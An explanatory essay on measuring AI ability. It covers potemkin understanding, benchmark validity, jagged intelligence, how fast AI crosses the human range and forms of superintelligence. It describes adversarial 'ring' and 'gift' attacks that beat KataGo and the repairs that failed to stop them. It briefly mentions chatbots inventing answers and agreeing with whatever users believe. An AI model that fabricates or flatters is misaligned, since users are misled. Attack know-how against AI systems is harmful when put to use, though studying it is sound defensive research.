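A teacher can find out whether pupils understand haiku by asking a few questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a set of questions a "keystone" if only a person who understood the concept would answer them all correctly.

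"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses the term "keystones" for questions that people can all answer correctly only if they understand a concept. It argues that an exam made of keystones is a valid test for an AI only if the AI misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise, the AI can pass the exam without understanding the concept, which the paper calls "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages. In the paper's example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

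Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still made many mistakes in using it:

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example of the concept (guessing gives 50%) | about 28% |
| Producing an example | 40% |
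| Editing something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

The published figure for the first task is 55%, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that guessing would count as 100%.

They also had models produce an example or a non-example, then judge it in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. Consistency did not guarantee correct use, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was nearly as consistent as o3-mini but no better than most of the others at producing and editing examples.

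These results show a wide gap between defining a concept and using it, but they don't establish that a person who had the concept could never make the same mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues reviewed the failures and judged that people wouldn't make them, but did not report giving the tasks to a comparison group. Plenty of economics students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. Some of the questions asked whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and people who know the definition might well disagree with the experts.

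Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that a correct definition alone is too weak a sign of understanding. When they also required some correct uses of the concept, models were only modestly more likely to pass a further test. But passing required ten more correct answers in a row, which a model that was right 90% of the time would manage only about 35% of the time. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with current ones.

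### Superhuman at Go and easy to beat

The board game Go offers the clearest example of an AI with great skill and a glaring gap in its ability. The input format can't explain the gap, because the program receives the board in the same form as it did in training.

The program KataGo plays Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a second program that learned to beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to detect that its ring was in danger. The attacking program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

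Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training. The researchers themselves put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. They also built a new program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network. After each repair, they trained new attackers:

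| Program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| With ring positions in training, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| With more such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

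KataGo needs to examine only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level, so it could search more than enough positions in all these games. In the "gift" attack, it pointlessly let the attacker capture two stones, which led to disaster elsewhere on the board.

The repairs helped. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, and more thinking time often made attacks less effective. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, the new ring attack beat that version in only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. But new attackers, often using a small fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo, kept finding variations that a person could easily handle.

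David Wu, KataGo's creator, gives a plausible explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players use a rule of thumb about nearby points to judge whether a space inside a group makes it safe. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for rings, which are rare in normal games. Rings also fool people at first, but people usually understand them quickly once someone explains. A neural network needs examples of many different combinations, and there are too many to cover. Wu says KataGo now judges most of the old problem positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved.

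KataGo began switching to stronger transformer networks in the summer of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of them against ring attacks, but the result for the earlier transformer program suggests that changing the type of network won't stop these attacks by itself.

KataGo had learned a way to judge when stones are safe that works in nearly every position in normal play, but it was not the general rule someone might have assumed from its victories. Losing to this trick is therefore not evidence that it plays ordinary games badly. The gap in what it learned hardly matters unless the opponent knows about it, in which case it can decide most games. The same may apply to other AI systems that face people with a reason to look for their weaknesses.

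### What does a hard exam measure?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular test, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance.

Exams for people can be short because they sample skills that tend to go together. A law exam may never check whether candidates would notice a page missing from a contract, because nearly everyone who can pass would notice. An AI might pass the exam and not notice. Mitchell adds that these exams rely on candidates not having memorised large parts of the internet.

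Kearns suggests that using many tests would give a better estimate than using one, since their flaws should average out. This works for flaws that differ from test to test, such as wrong answers in the marking key, but not for flaws the tests share. If ten law exams all supply complete documents, a model's average score still can't show whether it would notice a missing page.

Some hard successes need no such inference, because the task is worth doing for its own sake. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is valuable whatever else Claude can do. Construct validity is in doubt only when someone treats the proof as evidence of other abilities.

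### From the benchmark to the job

Even a test that measures the right skills can mislead if it mixes them in different proportions from the job. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, where the pylons are tasks whose answers the AI knows. The AI does well on tasks near a pylon. Between pylons it has to infer the answer from what it knows on either side, and it does worst in the middle of a long span.

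Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span under their feet is therefore:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A walker who considers any span over 6 metres too risky should stay off this bridge, even though its average span looks safe. In Gans's full model, where the pylons are randomly spaced, the span under the walker is on average twice as long as the average span.

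Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans thinks this helps explain why better models still fail in surprising ways. A walker who could see the pylons would do better by crossing only the short spans. Similarly, an AI that is too unreliable to use for everything may still be worth using if people can tell which tasks it does well.

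The comparison works only for a benchmark that counts every span once, whatever its length. A benchmark of randomly chosen real requests would already give the long spans their full weight. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans makes the more general point that an AI does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organisation mostly needs it for the tasks it handles worst.

Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 2% of letters and 20% of cost estimates. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 11%. A firm whose work is 90% letters would see an error rate of 3.8%, and one whose work is 90% estimates would see 18.2%. The benchmark therefore understates the AI's accuracy for the first firm and overstates it for the second. Gans recommends that companies publish scores for each type of task so that customers can weight them to match their own work.

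### When is a failure informative?

A failure is more informative if it recurs. Suppose a model slips at random on 3% of easy questions, but has a real gap in 1% of topics, where it fails 90% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that the user has found a gap is about 23%. If the model also gets a second question on the same topic wrong, the chance rises to about 90%. The second question should be a new one, since repeating the first may only show that the model handles that wording badly.

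The meaning of a failure also depends on whether it persists in another format. If a model miscounts the letters in a word written normally but counts them correctly when they are spaced out, there is no reason to doubt that it can count. But the failure still matters to anyone who can't change the format. For example, a household robot that misreads its camera images can't switch to a written description of the room.

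Finally, the failed task should share a component with the user's intended work. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is a reason not to trust a model with crosswords or the characters in a serial number, but it has little bearing on whether the model can summarise a contract. Failing the kiwi problem, which looks just as trivial, is more relevant to contracts because solving it requires ignoring a detail that doesn't affect the answer, and contracts are full of such details. A lawyer whose model keeps making this mistake has good reason to check its summaries.

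## How far is it from an ordinary person to a genius?

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from a beginner's level to beating the best human players. In mathematics, AI went from a schoolchild's level to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about five years. The distance from an ordinary person to a genius depends on the field, the measure and the starting point.

The *human range* is the gap between the weakest and the best human performance. How wide people think it is affects what they expect from AI. A well-known argument implies that an AI of average human ability is much closer to the top of this range than it may seem. The distance may seem very long because someone who is average at mathematics at 30 almost never becomes a great mathematician.

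### The "village idiot" and Einstein

The argument starts from a diagram in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. He thought most people picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein were side by side, and the line continued far to the right.

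He argued from anatomy. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein perhaps had some minor genetic "engine tweaks". In brain design, the village idiot is much closer to Einstein than to a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

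A list of shared parts doesn't show how far apart two minds are. One reader of the essay replied that mice have all three parts too, so the same reasoning would imply that a mouse is close to Einstein in intelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom added a prediction that is not in Yudkowsky's essay, about how long AI would take to get from village idiot to genius. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, notes that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* follows Yudkowsky in placing the village idiot closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom imagined AI reaching the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more again. "A few moments later", he said, AI would be beyond the physicist Ed Witten. He was more cautious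 in the book, where, as Brundage points out, he accepted that a slow transition "cannot be excluded".

The full argument has four steps:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. The difference in intelligence between an ordinary person and a genius is therefore small compared with the difference between a chimpanzee and an ordinary person.
3. Turning an AI of ordinary human ability into a genius will therefore take little extra work.
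4. AI will therefore cross the human range quickly, and people will have little warning.

### One line, three distances

Yudkowsky's line has no units, and it represents three different distances in the argument. Step 1 is about brain design. Step 2 is about intelligence, which people usually judge by performance. Steps 3 and 4 are about the effort and time developers need. A small distance of one kind doesn't guarantee a small distance of another.

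A reader put a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2008, distinguishing the effort needed to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales but doubted that they would diverge as much as his critics thought. He also warned that a biased measure of performance can produce a gap of any size. For example, Einstein scores one and nearly everyone else scores zero on a scale that counts how many times a person has invented general relativity.

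Even a single measure can give opposite answers about which gap is larger. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, considered comparing species by encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger if you divide the scores (a factor of 5 compared with 3), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger if you subtract them (5 points compared with 2).

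Measures of human performance differ just as much in the gap they show. The psychologist David Wechsler argued in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) that on many physical and mental measures, the best person in a thousand does only two or three times as well as the worst. But AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

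Scientific output probably exaggerates differences in ability. A physicist who is slightly better than all her colleagues can solve problems that none of them could, and she gets the credit for each, whereas a cleaner who is slightly better than his colleagues cleans only slightly more.

### Why similar brains can perform so differently

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, rejects the inference that if two minds have similar designs, it takes little effort to get from one to the other. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some can drive at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose own car is still slower than all of them might conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best.

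The inventor would be wrong, because a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank. Someone could fix the tank in an afternoon, since nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into the rocket car, while none has gone into the home-made one. The cleverest people may likewise be "better instantiations of the same design" rather than examples of a better design.

Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person long ago, and nobody concluded from this that it was about to overtake living people.

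She also explains why people might differ so much. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will vary widely in ability, no matter how hard it would be to design a better brain. The size of the human range would then be weak evidence of how hard it is for engineers to cross it.

So the similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI will go quickly from ordinary human ability to genius, but it might still do so. An AI company's system might have a nearly complete design with one serious fault, like a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, and fixing that fault could improve it enormously.

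*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* accepts the point about broken parts and distinguishes competence from the ability to learn. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has practised for several hours a day since he was five, so his lead over someone who never plays mostly reflects practice. People may differ much less in how fast they learn. Yudkowsky's picture could therefore be roughly right about learning speed, even though people's skills differ enormously. A machine can also match a person's competence while learning much more slowly. The Go program AlphaGo needed about 100 million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000.

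### How long did machines take?

AI Impacts also measured crossing times directly. Its 2020 series *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* includes estimates for chess, Go, English draughts, StarCraft (a video game of strategy) and image classification:

| Field | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best player | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Better than the best player | About 38 |
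| Go | Beginner | Better than the best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Strong professional | About 21 |
| Classifying images | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The chess figures are the most detailed. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A beginner is rated about 800 and a world champion about 2,800. AI Impacts found that programs improved steadily, taking roughly 40 years just to climb from 1,300 to 2,800. Several of the other games show a similar pattern. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) adds backgammon, which took about two decades.

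Image classification fits Bostrom's view better. Programs needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person at naming what was in a photograph, and then only three more to match a trained one. But training may improve people much less at this task than at chess, so the programs may have had a much smaller gap to close in those three years.

Grace infers that a general AI would also take some time to cross the human range. If it combined many narrow skills that each improved gradually, its overall ability would probably improve gradually too. She acknowledges that most of her examples are board games and that a general AI might improve differently.

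AI might go from ordinary to genius level faster in other fields than it did in chess if it gains more there from extra computing power. By one estimate, chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. A very rough calculation from human brain sizes and test scores suggests that doubling the size of a brain would add about 300 points. At those rates, a chess program would need 25 to 50 doublings to climb 1,500 points, while a system that improved as brains do would need five. If hardware doubled every two years, the climb would take the chess program at least 50 years and the other system 10. The estimate for brains is too speculative to support a forecast, but it shows that slow progress in chess doesn't rule out much faster progress elsewhere.

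### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data. He considered four ways both might be right, and had objections to the first three.

He began with Grace's own explanation, harmful mutations. They could explain why people differ, but he still expected the gap between a mouse and an average person to be much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. If so, AI should have spent far longer below the human range than inside it.

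Perhaps, then, the brain isn't built for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks, and it is extremely slow despite the computer's power. Most people may play chess in this roundabout way, while masters use more of the brain's real power. A bad player could then be nearly as bad as possible despite having a powerful brain. But this explanation should not apply to driving, which uses skills that brains are built for. When Alexander wrote in 2017, driverless cars seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

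His third suggestion was that an AI may never really be at a human level. It may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. He thought this was often true but was surprised that the average fell there so regularly. One of his readers had a good answer, which is that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance of winning, and so don't hold them for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

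Finally, Alexander considered the possibility that the human range really is immense. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's 200 at the same rate, and would spend most of that time inside the human range.

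As weak evidence, he noted that brain volumes in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. He thought this difference of 450 cubic centimetres was about as large as the one between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's, which is actually at least 550. He favoured this last explanation mainly because he couldn't think of a better one.

All four explanations concern slow crossings of the human range. Language models have since crossed parts of it much faster, so a good explanation would also have to account for why the speed varies.

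### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2021, OpenAI tested a language model on word problems for schoolchildren. According to the company's *Solving math word problems*, the system got 55% of them right, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 got 60%.

The next milestones came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's problems, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into a formal language for them, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI were given the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. Each scored 35, which was enough for gold, though five teenagers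 beat both with full marks.

Sixteen months later, in November 2026, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with an expert guiding it. A result from 2 December seems to have depended less on an expert. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), one of Anthropic's internal models found the argument settling a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and the company's researchers then confirmed it.

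AI therefore took about five years to get from roughly the level of a schoolchild in mathematics to results that no mathematician had been able to reach. This is about a tenth of the time that chess took, but far longer than "a few moments". AI companies have also spent vastly more in the 2020s than anyone ever spent on chess programs, so five years of progress in mathematics may represent more work than 49 years of progress in chess.

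### Catching up with professional forecasters

Forecasting is a useful second test because nobody can look up the answers in advance. The website Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events. Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a contest that ran from July to October 2023 (*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, 2023). Its forecasts were significantly less accurate than the typical forecast of the human participants, and not significantly better than answering 50% to every question.

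Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it was 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

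So AI went from guessing to matching professionals in less than three years, and it closed the last 20 points of the gap in about one year. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 forecast alone in 2023, while the later results come from teams. Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy, so a single system may still be some way behind the professional team.

### The argument over the diagram in 2025

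In 2025 someone wrote on the social network X that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart with the village idiot and Einstein "was completely wrong". Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He defended the rest of his position, arguing that the crossing so far had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

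Critics on the forum LessWrong still objected. One called the chart the most obvious example of how wrong Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been about AI. Others recalled that in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected AI to leap ahead in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", but AI had not advanced that fast in any field.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the diagram was about the vast space to the right of Einstein, not about time. One critic accepted this and withdrew his objection, but Yudkowsky told him he needn't have, acknowledging that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. The defenders had a better point about the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky was describing a sudden leap to something far beyond anything else in existence, and gradual improvement in today's models doesn't rule out such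 a leap later.

Another defence was that developers train language models mainly to imitate human writing, most of which comes from ordinary people. Models could therefore reach an ordinary level quickly, but would then slow down because geniuses have written so little. Mathematics doesn't show this slowdown. Models took almost four years to get from schoolchild level to Olympiad gold, and only 16 months to get from there to the Riemann proof. But mathematics may be an exception, because its answers are so easy to check.

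Some defenders went further and doubted that current models have the kind of general intelligence the diagram was about. If they are right, nobody has tested the prediction yet, and the past few years provide no evidence for or against it.

Yudkowsky also said he had won the one clear bet on the subject. He apparently meant two forecasts of whether an AI could win gold at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. He had put the chance at 16% or more, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, had put it at about 8%. Neither man thought gold was likely, and the gold medals favour Yudkowsky's view by only about two to one.

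His revised estimate of the time has held up well in mathematics. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, two and a half years before the Riemann proof, and that gap is about 3% of 75 years. Bostrom's "few moments" has not held up in any of the fields here.

### Where does the range begin?

Yudkowsky's choice of GPT-4o as the starting point makes a large difference to his answer, and other choices would be just as defensible. Mathematics shows how much the choice matters:

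| Starting point | Year | Years until the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| A program solves calculus problems | 1961 | 65 |
| A language model nearly matches children on word problems | 2021 | 5 |
| Models reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2025 | 1.3 |

Someone who chooses the first row will think the human range is enormous, and someone who chooses the last will think AI passed through it very quickly. The 1961 program could solve only one kind of problem, so it is a poor match for an ordinary person. The language model of 2021 was also a poor match for the children, who could do many things it couldn't. An AI's abilities enter the human range at different times, so there is no single date when the AI reaches it.

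Even for a single skill, it is often hard to date when an AI overtook the average person. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to measure how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability, found that researchers had tested some programs only against experts. Such tests don't show when a program passed the average, so an AI that has been improving for years may seem to have become good suddenly.

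The point when AI reaches the top of the human range is no easier to date. A chess program has reached it when it can beat the world champion, but mathematics has no such match. Some people might count proving a famous conjecture, but that is only part of what a great mathematician does, and others might wait until AI can choose important questions and develop new theories without help.

How much warning people get therefore depends partly on what they measure. In spring 2025, professional forecasters were 20 points ahead of AI. Someone who knew only that, and considered how long it takes a person to become a professional forecaster, would probably have expected them to stay ahead for years. Knowing that AI had been no better than guessing less than two years earlier would have given that person a reason to expect the gap to close sooner.

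## Would a superintelligent AI resemble a human genius?

A superintelligent AI probably wouldn't resemble a human genius very closely. It would exist in many copies, work much faster than a person and very likely have uneven abilities, even if every ability were superhuman. People picture it as a genius mainly because that is the closest comparison they have for something beyond the human range.

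Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition covers only how well the system performs, not how many such systems there would be or whether their best and worst subjects would be the ones we expect of a brilliant person.

### From one clever machine to a country of them

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing thought this would humble people even if they could keep control by switching off the power at the right moments.

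In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far outdoes "any man however clever" at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that it would be the last invention people needed to make. Discussions of AI almost always include this argument, as Gizmodo notes, but they often omit Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

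I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He used the clever man only as a standard of comparison. Nobody is the best at every intellectual activity, so a machine that met his definition would be unlike any person who has ever lived.

The best-known recent version comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He described an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could do anything a remote worker can do on a computer and carry out tasks lasting weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The word "country" adds to "genius" the idea of many workers who can cooperate.

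The first essay was mostly about benefits, such as faster medical research. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei used the phrase to describe a danger. He imagined 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027, and asked how a national security adviser should assess them. Fortune (2026) opened its report with his suggested answer, that they might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

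Amodei concedes that the analogy between AIs and human geniuses is imperfect, because the AIs' motives could be anything from complete obedience to something quite alien. He is less cautious about their abilities. His definition gives proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels as examples of the same level of intelligence, which assumes that AIs will gain both abilities together. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is very little evidence of how well Claude writes novels.

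### Einstein in a box

Yudkowsky objected to the genius picture long before Amodei's essays, in a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In his draft, Yudkowsky (2006) complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein instead of humans in general. The general factor of intelligence describes differences between people, which he compares to differences of a few millimetres in height among giants, rather than what separates all people from mice.

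Someone who makes this mistake will imagine a superintelligence as "book-smarts-in-a-box", superb at chess and mathematics but no better than a professor at persuading people or planning a campaign. They may add that intelligence is no match for guns or money. Yudkowsky replies that people used their intelligence to invent both, and that less intelligent animals such as mice don't use money. He doesn't think it helps to imagine a political genius such as Bismarck instead of Einstein, since Bismarck was also a gifted human.

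Social skill and strategy are mental abilities, so a machine could have them. But a machine that is good at mathematics won't necessarily have them. In people, these abilities rest on a shared biological inheritance, and a machine would have to acquire them some other way.

Yudkowsky also describes a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. In related stories about God, people who said that God could attend to many things at once still retold events as if he dealt with them one at a time. The Uncomp group also made the computer too human, though less so. Knowing that an AI can do many things at once evidently doesn't stop people from imagining that it does them one at a time, as a person would.

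### Three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* divides the idea into three forms:

| Form | Meaning | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does all that a human mind can do, but much faster | A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon |
| Collective | Many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group | An Earth with a million times as many people has 700,000 living geniuses of Newton's calibre |
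| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind, and vastly smarter | A mind is as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's |

Only the last of these is much like a genius, who stands out for the quality of their thinking. Amodei's "country of geniuses" has some features of all three.

The forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one.

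The economist Glen Weyl thinks collective superintelligence is thousands of years old. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he wants people to think of it as a self-regulating system, like the earth in James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis. Bostrom's definition excludes today's societies because he sets the threshold far above what any group can now do. But he accepts that modern humanity might come close to superintelligence by Stone Age standards. The two disagree more about where to put the threshold than about what societies can do.

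### How much work could a million copies do?

Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first. Once a company has trained an AI, it can start another copy with the same skills as soon as it has the computers to run it. A small example shows what this means for the supply of work. Suppose that:

- a company runs 1 million copies
- each copy works 10 times as fast as a person, the low end of Amodei's range
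- the copies run all year, or 8,760 hours, while a person works 2,000 hours
- an hour's work by a copy, at human speed, is as good as an hour's work by a human researcher

The copies then supply, in one year:

1,000,000 × 10 × (8,760 / 2,000) = 43.8 million person-years

That is 120,000 person-years of work every day. Amodei's 50 million geniuses, at ten times human speed, would supply about 2.2 billion person-years of work each year. In the same passage, he writes that AI can work hundreds of times faster than people, which would raise the total at least tenfold.

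The total combines the speed of each copy with the number of copies, but the two have different effects. Each copy does about 44 years of work in a year, roughly a whole career. If a problem needs 44 years of thought in which every step depends on the one before, the answer will take a year, whether the company runs one copy or a million.

Alpöge's proof shows that the volume of work can matter even in mathematics. A genius who wrote 200 finished lines of Lean code a day, 250 days a year, would still need 340 years to write the roughly 17 million lines that Rubinstein reports.

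#### What the copies would have to wait for

Amodei doesn't expect his country of AI geniuses to transform the world overnight. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and particle physicists lack data more than ideas. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, five spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. If the AI copies cut the thinking to almost nothing, the drug will still take five years, so millions of person-years of work will only have doubled the speed.

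It is also unclear how much extra researchers add. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted the discoveries in four lists of important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so on his figures the extra scientists added almost no important discoveries.

The way the lists are compiled may explain this, since compilers could pick a similar number of highlights for each period regardless of how much happened. A physicist in the same discussion gave another explanation, that the easy discoveries are made first. The first paper on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, reported fairly simple measurements and led to a Nobel Prize. A few years later, researchers had to stack several perfect sheets and attach wires at exact points to get a publishable result.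 He also doubted that science would keep its present pace with as few scientists as it had in the 1700s.

Amodei is more optimistic, at least about biology. He thinks that if there were many more talented researchers, the most important discoveries could come ten or more times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay is good evidence that they missed an opportunity. He also notes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, and takes this as a sign of skill. It could equally reflect the money and freedom that scientists tend to get after their first success.

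#### Shared skills and shared mistakes

A group of copies would differ from a human research institute in other ways. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that digital minds might share memories and that their owners could edit them. Current language models don't automatically pool what they learn, but one copy can pass its notes to another, and a developer can use the results to train the next version of the model they share.

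A superintelligent AI could also combine skills that no person combines. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) observes that people can't merge their skills in one head, while a single AI could in theory have every skill that any machine has. Some of these skills have no human counterpart. Researchers have built programs that estimate a speaker's appearance from their voice, and others that work out a password from the sound of typing.

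The copies would share weaknesses too. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI copy each have an even chance of missing a mistake in a proof. Ten human reviewers working independently will all miss it only about once in 1,000 times. Ten copies that always agree will miss it half the time, just as one copy would. Real copies of a model vary from one run to the next, so they would do better, but a million of them would still be less useful than a million independent experts.

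### Savant systems

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that AI could surpass people without ever having the abilities of a normal person. She uses "strict AGI" to mean an artificial general intelligence whose performance on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. On what she calls the Standard View, developers will build strict AGI first, and it will then improve itself until it is superintelligent.

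She expects AI to skip that stage. Chatbots can already do things that nobody can, such as write a ten-page paper in seconds. They also have faults that are unusual in people, such as routinely making up answers or agreeing with whatever the user believes. She calls them "savant systems", after savant syndrome. Even if developers corrected every fault, the chatbots would still be far too fast and well read to pass for human, and she can't see why anyone would hold them back just to satisfy a definition. Yampolskiy imagines a company that does this, unveiling a "human-level" AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 and explaining that most people can't either.

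This is a convincing argument that AI will never match the human profile exactly. Anyone who waits for an AI to behave like a person before taking superintelligence seriously may therefore wait too long. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the development of AI to climbing a mountain. Every hiker who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, but hikers can take different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that intelligence has a single summit.

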